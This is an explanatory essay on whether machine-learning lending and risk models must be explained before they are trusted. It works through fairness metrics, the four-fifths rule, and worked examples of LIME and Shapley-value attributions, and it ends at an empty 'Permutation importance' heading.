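# Explainability as the First Step in Deciding Whether to Trust a Machine-Learning Model

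## What it means to explain a model and to trust it

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning model arrives at its results. It matters most when a model helps decide something serious about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or bail. Many lenders, regulators and researchers want this understanding first, because they doubt that anyone can judge whether a model is fair or fit for use without it. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy study by the US nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, calls transparency an "urgent threshold question" for lenders and their regulators. Others disagree that this question has to come first. The dispute is hard to follow without defining some terms, partly because the people in it use the same words for different things.

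### From past cases to a score

A machine-learning model is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into a prediction. A lender that wants to predict defaults starts with a file of old loans. The file records each loan's inputs (such as income, debts and late payments) and its outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid. In training, a learning algorithm searches the file for patterns that link inputs to outcomes and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the old loans well. The developers then test the model on other old loans that they kept out of the training file. If the accuracy satisfies them, the lender uses the model to turn a new applicant's inputs into a score, such as a 7% chance of default, and approves everyone who scores below a cut-off the lender chooses.

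The procedure assumes that future applicants resemble past ones. It also carries over any flaws in the training data. FinRegLab notes that bias can come from training data that are inaccurate, reflect past discrimination, or include too few cases from some groups.

For decades lenders did this with logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each input a single weight and combines the results into a probability. Anyone with a little training can look at a short regression and see how much each input counts. Many newer models are boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, or neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of simple calculations. According to FinRegLab, the most complicated lending models often have hundreds or thousands of inputs, some of which the algorithm built from the others.

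Interactions between inputs add to the difficulty caused by their number. Ten inputs form 45 pairs and 500 inputs form 124,750, and any pair may affect the prediction in a way that neither input does alone. In one of FinRegLab's examples, late mortgage payments are a strong sign of default when the applicant owes more than $200,000. A rise in the same input may lower the predicted risk for one applicant and raise it for another. Inputs also overlap. A model may contain several slightly different measures of past mortgage trouble, which makes it unclear which of them accounts for the score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) concluded in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly to a prediction, no user will understand why the model made it, even if the user can inspect every weight.

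A model is a black box if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) pointed out that this can happen because the model is too complex or because it is secret. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will commit another crime. It needs more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company released it. If so, publishing COMPAS would solve the problem. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would do little, because people cannot follow how the network works by reading them.

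### Trust and explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust. A person trusts a prediction when she is willing to act on it, and she trusts a model when she expects it to behave reasonably on new cases once it is in use. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and an explanation shows that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu and decide whether to accept this one prediction.

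A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model must judge whether to trust it as a whole, not just one of its predictions. Accuracy on past cases, the obvious evidence, can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, in the training cases and in those set aside for testing. A model that relied on the ID number would do well on the test cases but could fail in the clinic. Trust in either sense is an attitude of the user, and users can trust a bad model.

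Explanations divide along roughly the same line. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as why a lender refused an applicant, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide for non-technical readers, uses the example of a weather app that combines several forecasts. A global explanation would describe how the app weights each forecast by its recent accuracy in a given place, and a local explanation would name the forecasts that mattered most for today's prediction in one town. Inferring one kind of explanation from the other is risky. A recent bankruptcy might decide the few applications in which it appears but have almost no influence on the lender's decisions as a whole, because most applicants have never been bankrupt.

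Most of these explanations describe the model, not the world. An explanation may correctly report that a credit model lowers the scores of people who have recently opened several cards, whether or not opening cards causes anyone to default. FinRegLab notes that an account of the model's calculation can help expose a mistake in an applicant's file, but an applicant who wants to become a better risk may need to know what causes default.

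Some models need no separate explanation because they are simple enough in form to be read directly. These are called interpretable models. Rudin gives an example that predicts arrest within two years using three rules. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A learning algorithm produced these rules from data, but they fit on an index card and anyone can apply them.

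A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Often the method builds a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The best-known techniques are LIME, which does this around a single case, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. With the three rules, the text on the card is the model, so the reader sees exactly what the computer calculates. A post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. Its faithfulness is how correctly it describes the model, and much of the later argument depends on this.

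The boundary between the two is not sharp. Rudin herself thinks that interpretability depends on the field and has no all-purpose definition. Even decision trees, which are usually considered readable, can be too large to take in at a glance. Defenders of complex models told FinRegLab about trees with 50 or 100 layers. Many practitioners also use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

### What counts as fair

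There are several ways to measure fairness, and they measure different things. The simplest compares approval rates. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by another's, so a ratio of 1 means there is no gap. If a lender approves 40% of the applicants from one group and 50% from another, the ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.80.

The figure of 0.80 is familiar in American employment law. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, has a "four-fifths rule" in guidelines that date from 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. But a smaller gap can count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. For example, a difference between 50 and 40 approvals could easily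 be chance with 100 applicants in each group, but the same difference in approval rates could not be with 10,000 in each. Even so, Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many computer scientists have taken the ratio as a measure of whether a tool complies with anti-discrimination law.

The standing of the 80% threshold was always doubtful for loans. FinRegLab reports that no one has formally recognised it there and that firms set their own thresholds. Its standing is now doubtful for hiring too, because on June 9, 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw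 Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio is still useful to calculate, whether or not the rule survives.

Approval rates do not show whether the model was right about anyone. For that, a lender has to compare error rates, which it can do only for people whose outcomes it knows. Suppose a test file contains 200 past borrowers, 100 from each group, and the model would approve 50 from group A and 40 from group B. It would have approved 48 of the 60 people in group A who repaid their loans and 35 of the 50 in group B who did. So it would have turned away 20% of the borrowers who repaid in A and 30% of those in B.

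| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test file | 100 | 100 |
| Approved by the model | 50 | 40 |
| Actually repaid | 60 | 50 |
| Repaid, but refused by the model | 12 (20%) | 15 (30%) |

A second model could give all 40 of its group B approvals to people who repaid. It would then turn away 10 of the 50 good borrowers there, or 20%, the same share as in group A. Its adverse impact ratio would still be 0.80. The two models have the same approval rates, but only the first turns away good borrowers more often in one group than in the other.

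Another test is to change only the protected characteristic (a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination) in one person's file and see whether the result changes. The three-rule model above fails this test because it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age and record.

When groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that actually defaults or reoffends, no model can satisfy all the common fairness measures at once. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) show this mathematically.

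A model can pass the single-person test and still treat men and women differently. US law generally bars lenders from using race or sex in their models, and if sex is not an input, changing it cannot change the score, so the model passes automatically. But the model may still use a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about the protected characteristic. FinRegLab's examples include census block identifiers, certain magazine subscriptions and some classifications of occupation. Proxies are harder to find in a complex model because several inputs that each look harmless may act as a proxy in combination. It is also not always clear that a correlated input should be removed. Income, for example, tends to vary with race but also affects whether a person can repay.

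### Who holds the model

How far anyone can check these things depends on who made the model. An organisation that builds its own has the code, the training data and records of design decisions. With a vendor model, which another company developed and sells, licenses or runs over the internet, the buyer has only what the contract provides. Many organisations rely on vendor models. FinRegLab describes community banks and other small lenders as particularly dependent on outside scoring models because they lack the analysts and technology to build their own, which also makes it hard for them to supervise the vendor.

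There are three broad kinds of access to a model. A person with document access sees only documents, which can be a short summary or full records of development and testing. A person with query access can send inputs to the model and see the outputs. Full access includes the code, the weights and the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses finer categories, with a "grey-box" level for partial views of the model's workings and a separate "outside-the-box" category for documents, source code and data. Query access is the weakest form of access to a trained model itself, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors usually call it "black-box access", which is confusing because a person can have query access to a model that is simple inside.

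There are three main views on what to do with a model that people cannot follow. Some, including Ribeiro and colleagues, argue that accuracy figures are not enough and that people should see the reasons behind a model's predictions before they rely on it. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models people can read directly instead of adding explanations afterwards. Others argue that an organisation can measure and reduce a model's errors and the gaps between groups before anyone explains how the model works. They can cite FinRegLab's finding that the most powerful methods for managing fairness in lending models did not necessarily depend on explaining the model first.

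## The case for explaining a model first

Ribeiro and colleagues want people to see a model's reasons because accuracy on past cases can mislead, as in their example of the patient ID numbers. The cases developers set aside for testing come from the same source as the training data, so any quirk of the source appears in both. Conditions can also change between collecting the data and using the model.

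Another of their examples is a model that sorts messages from old online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages set aside for testing. The researchers then applied LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a single prediction, and found that the contributing words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. The model also relied on the names of people who posted often.

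To see how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject and compared the model with a second version, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. The original was more accurate on the discussion-group messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on the web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), where guessing would have scored about 50%. A developer who relied on the accuracy figures for the messages would have chosen the wrong model. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations for a few messages. Other recruits marked words they thought the original model should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total for each final model, the retrained models did much better on the web pages,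 although the recruits did not know the pages existed.

The paper's best-known experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. The researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

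The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the model called a husky, and a husky on snow, which it called a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. The researchers then showed them the same ten pictures with explanations that marked the parts of each image that had contributed to the prediction, and asked the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue.

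Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12 named snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. The change is large for such a small group, but no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so answering twice may explain some of it. The experiment also used only a bad model, so it does not show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good one too.

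### Useful, necessary or first

People who argue for explaining models often treat three claims as one. The weakest is that explanation is useful, because it sometimes reveals faults that other checks miss. A stronger claim is that explanation is necessary, because nobody can properly judge whether a model is fair or fit for use without it. The strongest is that explanation must come first, because the results of other checks mean little until someone knows how the model works. A check can be necessary without coming first. For example, a house buyer may need both a survey and a title search but can get them in either order.

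The experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues support the claim that explanation is useful, but they do not show that it is necessary, since testing the model on 819 web pages on each subject exposed the same fault without any explanation. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post that introduced the method to a wider audience, recommends that accuracy "should not be your only metric for assessing trust", which is more modest than asking developers to stop measuring it.

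DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, gave a reason to think that testing a model on data from another source is not enough. They rebuilt the kind of model that several research groups had recently published for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two collections therefore predicted the disease in the training data, whether or not it had any medical meaning.

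The models lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tried them on X-rays from Spain. Maps of the image regions that mattered most to the predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, arrows that someone had added, and the edges of the images. To check whether the side markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between infected and uninfected patients' X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when the new marker came from an infected patient's X-ray and fell when it came from an uninfected patient's, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

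So far, the Spanish X-rays had served as an outcome test, and the explanations had shown the cause of the result. But DeGrave and colleagues also found a shortcut that worked in both sets of data. Patient position differed between X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, both in the original collections and in the Spanish ones. A model that relied on position could therefore pass a test at the new hospitals without recognizing signs of the disease. The researchers concluded that explanation should be "a prerequisite to clinical deployment".

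This is a good argument that explanation is necessary when every available test set may share the same flaw. It is weaker when developers can collect better data, for example by X-raying all patients in the same position on the same machines. The researchers also recommended collecting better data. The argument does not support the claim that explanation must come first. Their study began by testing the models on X-rays from elsewhere, and the poor result was part of the reason to look inside the models.

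Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) generalized the argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Developers can test only for problems they can specify, and nobody can list every factor that might cause a credit model to discriminate. If people can see the model's reasons, they may notice a problem that no one thought to test for. The paper's example is gender bias in word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Nobody built the bias in on purpose, and researchers noticed it only afterwards.

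The same reasoning limits how often explanation is necessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote, "Not all ML systems require interpretability," and named postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance among the exceptions. People can do without an explanation if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if the system has been studied and used long enough to give them good reason to rely on it. They also noted that researchers who had formally defined fairness and privacy had made progress without interpretable models. On this view, lenders need explanations to the extent that they cannot state in advance everything they want from a fair model. They can easily state that approval rates should not fall below a certain ratio, but listing every unacceptable reason for a refusal is much harder.

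### From a gap to its cause

The main fairness argument for explaining a model first is that an explanation can help show why the model treats two groups differently, while an outcome test can show only that it does. The earlier table described a model that turned away 15 of the 50 good borrowers in group B and 12 of the 60 in group A. Suppose that three lenders each get this table. At the first, most of the 15 had short credit histories, so the model had little information about them. At the second, most had high debts relative to their incomes. At the third, most lived in census blocks where most residents belong to group B, and the model gave applicants from those blocks lower scores.

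The cause affects whether the gap is justified. Debt directly affects whether a person can repay, so the second lender has a defence that the third may lack. The cause also affects which fix would work. The first lender could look for other information about people with short histories, such as their bank transactions. The third could remove census blocks from its model. If the first lender did the same, little would change for the people it wrongly refuses, because its model hardly uses census blocks.

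Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) stated this point mathematically in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They called a fairness test oblivious if it uses only the joint distribution of the model's prediction, the true outcome and the protected characteristic, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs. Comparisons of approval rates and error rates are both oblivious. The paper showed that situations with different causes, which people might well judge differently, can have the same joint distribution. No oblivious test can tell them apart, however much data the lender has.

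Adding the model's inputs to the data does not always reveal whether a protected characteristic has a causal influence on the output. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves this with two cases that have the same joint distribution of protected characteristic, inputs and output. The characteristic causally influences the output in only one of them, but no test based only on observed data can detect the difference.

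These theorems show the limits of outcome tests but do not prove that explaining the model would supply the missing information. To know why a gap exists, a lender may have to know how race affects people's incomes, debts and addresses, which an explanation of the model's calculation does not include. Hardt and colleagues kept to oblivious tests, noting that the formulas and training data of many scores are not public, and that going further requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular inputs.

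The argument is strongest when it concerns proxies. American Banker's *Can AI's 'black box' problem be solved?* gives the example of a model that learns that members of a certain golf club are good credit risks. A lender could list possible proxies without examining the model, by measuring how closely each input correlates with race. But the model might ignore some of those inputs, and the list would miss proxies that arise from several inputs in combination. To find out which proxies the model uses, the lender has to examine what it relies on. However, *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) concludes that post hoc explanation methods often fail to identify this correctly.

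So the argument from diagnosis supports the claim that judging whether a gap is justified requires some understanding of the model, but it does not show that finding the gap requires an explanation. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and objected to those that treat explanation as a condition of fairness in general. A lender can show that a model meets a formal standard, such as equal approval rates, just by counting decisions.

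The argument also tends to start with the outcome test and use explanation afterward to look for the cause of a gap. A lender can sometimes repair a gap without knowing its cause. In FinRegLab's research, the traditional repair was to find the inputs that contributed most to the gap and drop or adjust them, but automated searches through many alternative models produced options with smaller gaps and greater accuracy.

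### How transparency became the threshold question in lending

Lenders also have a practical reason to consider explainability early. US law requires them to give reasons to applicants they refuse, so a lender that cannot explain a model's decisions may be unable to use it. Regulators justified this requirement partly as a way to prevent discrimination. FinRegLab's *The Use Of Machine Learning For Credit Underwriting* (2021) describes developers who start with the transparency they will need and then choose a type of model that provides it.

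Regulators reinforced the habit of explaining a model first. TruEra's *CFPB circular on black-box credit models*, a software vendor's summary for lenders, describes two cases. In August 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stressed explainability in its handbook on model risk management, the practice of validating and monitoring models. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders that they must give applicants specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms.

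Consumer groups wanted transparency mainly because they feared hidden discrimination. Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models* claims only that seeing how a model reaches a decision can help ensure that it does not discriminate. The organisation also petitioned the Bureau for clear guidance on machine learning in lending. Some vendors went further and treated explanation as a requirement. In PYMNTS's *Machine learning is the answer to the financial inclusion problem*, Merrill, speaking for a developer of lending models, called it irresponsible and unethical for a lender to use a model that it cannot explain, though Merrill had an interest in selling models that lenders can explain.

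FinRegLab called transparency an urgent threshold question in both 2021 and 2023, but its later wording was weaker, implying that explanation is useful rather than necessary. In 2021 it wrote that without enough transparency, "neither firms nor their regulators can evaluate" whether a model bases its decisions on sound and fair relationships. In 2023 it reported the concern of many lenders, advocates and researchers that without this understanding it "may be more difficult" to diagnose and reduce problems.

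Outside lending, too, people often mention explanation and fairness together. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. This shows that their drafters cared about both, but not that either depends on the other.

The clearest case for putting explanation first is in Leslie's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019), a public-sector guide from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Leslie calls understanding how AI systems work "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". He tells project teams to justify how they designed and introduced the system, explain its result in plain language, and justify that result to the people it affects. Teams should take the explanation as the "starting point" for justifying the result.

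The case for explaining a model first is hard to dispute for a single decision. If an agency refuses someone a benefit, an official cannot defend the refusal to her without knowing what it was based on. An adverse impact ratio of 0.95 would not help, because it describes groups and she is asking about her own case. The case is weaker for the model as a whole, because a team can measure error rates before it can explain any result. Leslie also asks teams to test their systems rigorously at every stage.

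Explanation may also come first simply because the data for an outcome test are not available yet. FinRegLab notes that a bank's compliance staff generally review lending decisions with recorded or estimated information about race and sex that the model's developers do not have. The developers cannot compare approval rates between groups, but they can ask whether each input has a defensible connection with default. A lender with a new type of loan can likewise examine how its model works at the outset, but it has to wait for borrowers to repay or default before it can calculate error rates. If the developers had the information about race and sex, or the lender had a few years of repayment records, they could run the outcome test first.

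## How the main explanation methods work

How much a lender can learn from an explanation depends on what the method calculates. Four widely used methods are LIME, Shapley values, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested the explanation tools of seven technology companies on credit models. Their benchmarks were open-source versions of LIME, permutation importance and SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They noted that many of the companies' products build on such techniques.

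To compare the methods, suppose a lender predicts default from whether an applicant has many credit cards and whether her utilisation is high, meaning that she has borrowed a large share of her total credit limit. One possible model, the joint model, predicts a 40% risk if both factors are present and 10% otherwise. Another, the additive model, starts at 10% and adds 15 percentage points for each factor present.

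| Applicant | Joint model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 10% |
| Many cards only | 10% | 25% |
| High utilisation only | 10% | 25% |
| Both factors | 40% | 40% |

Dana has both factors, so her risk is 40% under either model, and the lender rejects her application. If she pays down her balances before applying again, her risk falls to 10% under the joint model but only to 25% under the additive model.

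### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how much each input matters to one prediction by looking at how the model scores similar cases. The program makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues define the procedure in general terms. With squared error as the measure of fit, as in their own experiments, the formula is:

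$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x$ is the case to explain. Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a simplified description of that copy, a row of ones and zeros showing which features of $x$ it keeps. $G$ is the set of simple models the user allows, $g$ is one of them, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that grows with its complexity. The squared term is the gap between the predictions of $f$ and $g$ for the copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight. The "arg min" means choosing the $g$ that makes the total smallest, and that $g$ is the explanation $\xi(x)$.

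For tables of data such as credit files, the software sets the weight to

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-m}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs on which the copy differs from the case. The kernel width $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar. According to the LIME documentation, the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs. With two inputs, a copy of Dana's file that differs in one factor gets a weight of 0.64, and a copy that differs in both gets 0.41.

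Suppose the program makes equal numbers of the four possible kinds of copy. A weighted sum fits the additive model perfectly, with 10% plus 15 points for each factor. No weighted sum can reproduce the joint model, and the best fit is −1.1% plus 18.3 points for each factor. This puts Dana's risk at 35.4% instead of 40%, and the risk of an applicant with one factor at 17.1% instead of 10%.

Dana would therefore get nearly the same explanation from both models, with each factor counting against her by 15 points in one and about 18 in the other. The software also reports R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the simple model reproduces. It is 1.00 for the additive model but 0.76 for the joint model, a sign that the explanation fits the joint model less well. Dana would not see this difference if the lender gave her only the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful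 linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggested showing users an estimate of the fit.

The weights also depend on the settings. Halving the kernel width raises each factor's weight in the joint model from 18 points to about 26, and doubling it lowers the weight to about 16. The additive model's weights stay at 15. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives mathematically what the default version of LIME calculates. Some of its results are reassuring. When the model is a weighted sum, LIME's weight for each input is proportional to the model's own, and an input the model does not use gets zero, apart from random noise.

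Other results reveal problems with LIME. By default, it sorts each numerical input into four bins that hold equal shares of the data, and two cases that fall into the same bins get the same explanation even if the model scores them differently. In one test on a linear model with ten inputs, the researchers explained the same case, near the middle of the data, with four bins and then with five. With five, every weight fell close to zero. In another test, on a model trained on data about wine, changing the kernel width changed the sign of one input's weight, so the input appeared to raise the prediction at some widths and lower it at others.

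LIME makes the altered copies by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. This limits what the explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Greying out patches cannot explain this behaviour, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

Running LIME requires query access to the model and some background data. The program sends the model thousands of altered copies of the record being explained (5,000 by default for tables), using the background data to choose realistic values. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the background data need not be the model's training data, so an outsider with similar records can use LIME. But the program draws the value of each input separately, ignoring how inputs are related. Even if hardly anyone with many credit cards has low utilisation, LIME will test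 the model on many copies that combine the two.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between one prediction and a baseline among the inputs. The method adds the inputs to the baseline one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

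$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of input $i$, $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of $|S|$ inputs that leaves out $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are available, so the bracket is the change in the prediction when $i$ is added to $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial, as in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

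The baseline is an applicant with neither factor, whose risk is 10%. Under the joint model, adding Dana's many cards first changes nothing, and then adding her high utilisation raises the risk by 30 points. In the opposite order, utilisation adds nothing and cards add 30. Each factor therefore adds an average of 15 points. Under the additive model, each factor adds 15 points in either order, so its average is also 15. Dana therefore gets the same explanation from both models, even though they would predict different risks for her if she paid off her debts.

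This happens even though Shapley values have a strong mathematical justification. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered all explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up. They proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once:

- The numbers add up to the prediction (local accuracy).
- An input that is missing from the case gets zero (missingness).
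- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall (consistency).

These properties make the division of the 30 points reasonable, but a reader cannot reconstruct the model from it. With two yes-or-no inputs, a model makes four predictions, but the explanation has only three numbers, a baseline and one for each input. With twenty inputs, the model makes more than a million predictions and the explanation has 21 numbers.

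The number of groups also makes exact calculation impractical. The more complex baseline models in Blattner and Spiess's study used 652 inputs, and the number of possible groups of 652 inputs has 197 digits. Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, as a common framework with several ways to approximate the values. Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions as LIME does, but weights the groups differently:

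$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of groups of that size. The weight becomes infinite for the empty group and for the group of all inputs, which forces the weighted sum to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. For Dana, the sum must be 10% with neither factor and 40% with both. Under the joint model, all the error then falls on applicants with one factor, for whom the sum gives 25% instead of 10%. LIME spreads the error over all four kinds of applicant, which is why it gave each factor 18.3 points instead of 15.

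The choice of baseline changes the result. If the lender compares Dana with an applicant who has many cards but low utilisation, cards get zero points under both models, because Dana also has many cards. Utilisation gets 30 points under the joint model and 15 under the additive one. Lenders can also use the average prediction for a group of past applicants as the baseline. Suppose half of them have many cards and half have high utilisation, independently of each other. The average risk is 17.5% under the joint model and 25% under the additive model, so each of Dana's two factors gets 11.25 points under the joint model and 7.5 under the additive one.

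So a different baseline can separate these two models, but some ambiguity remains because other models would now get the same explanation as the joint model. For example, a model that puts the risk at 0% with neither factor, 15% with one and 40% with both also has an average risk of 17.5% and gives each of Dana's factors 11.25 points.

An average baseline also affects how people should read a small number. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the formula

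$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

where $w_j$ is the model's weight for input $j$, $x_j$ is the applicant's value and $E[x_j]$ is the average value. An applicant with an average income gets zero for income, however heavily the model weights it. Her income may still be the easiest thing to change if she wants a better score.

Kernel SHAP needs query access and background data that represent the baseline. Some faster versions of SHAP need more access to the model. The version for linear models, for example, calculates SHAP values directly from the model's weights.

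### How SHAP treats correlated inputs

To calculate a Shapley value, a program has to work out what the model would predict if some inputs were missing. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the program fills them in with values from background data and averages the predictions. There are two main ways to do this:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

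$x_S$ stands for the applicant's own values for the inputs in $S$, $X$ is a randomly chosen person from the background data, $X_{\bar S}$ is that person's values for the missing inputs, and $E$ is an average. The marginal version fills in the missing inputs with values from anyone in the background data, while the conditional version uses only people who match the applicant on the inputs in $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

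*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) showed how far explanations can diverge, using an example that adapts easily to credit. Suppose a model ignores cards and predicts a 40% risk with high utilisation and 10% without it. In the background data, half of the applicants have both factors and half have neither, so the average risk is 25%. Dana's prediction is 15 points above that.

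The marginal version fills in utilisation from everyone, so knowing only that Dana has many cards leaves the prediction at 25%. Cards get zero points and utilisation gets all 15. The conditional version fills in utilisation only from people with many cards, who all have high utilisation, so the same fact raises the prediction to 40% and adding utilisation afterwards changes nothing. In the opposite order, utilisation adds the 15 points and cards add none. Averaged over the two orders, each factor gets 7.5 points, even though the model does not use cards.

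Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is right. A model's inputs cause its output, so the natural way to measure an input's effect is to change it and hold the others fixed, even if the inputs are related in the real world. They conclude that an explanation should not credit an input the model does not use.

The marginal version has its own weakness. In the example, it runs the model on people with many cards and low utilisation, although the data contains no such people. The model's predictions for them may be arbitrary because training did not constrain them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as an out-of-distribution problem. It also notes that the conditional version requires a further model of how the inputs relate to each other, which the user has to build and get right.

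Which version to use depends partly on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared them in two settings. For loan applicants who wanted to know why a model gave them their score, the marginal version better showed which changes would alter it. For biologists looking for the real causes behind their data, the conditional version found more of them when the model used only a few inputs, but the marginal version did better when training had spread the model's weight over correlated inputs.

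Confusing the two versions could lead to mistakes about fairness. If a lender's data include race but the model does not use it, the marginal version always gives race a value of zero, even if the model uses proxies for race. The conditional version may give race a substantial value because other inputs carry information about it, so a substantial value does not show that the model uses race directly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reports that some researchers consider credit for indirect influence an advantage of the conditional version.

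People who say they used SHAP may have used either version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, but approximated it with the marginal one by assuming independent inputs. The SHAP software for linear models can calculate both, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the results. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

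### Permutation importance

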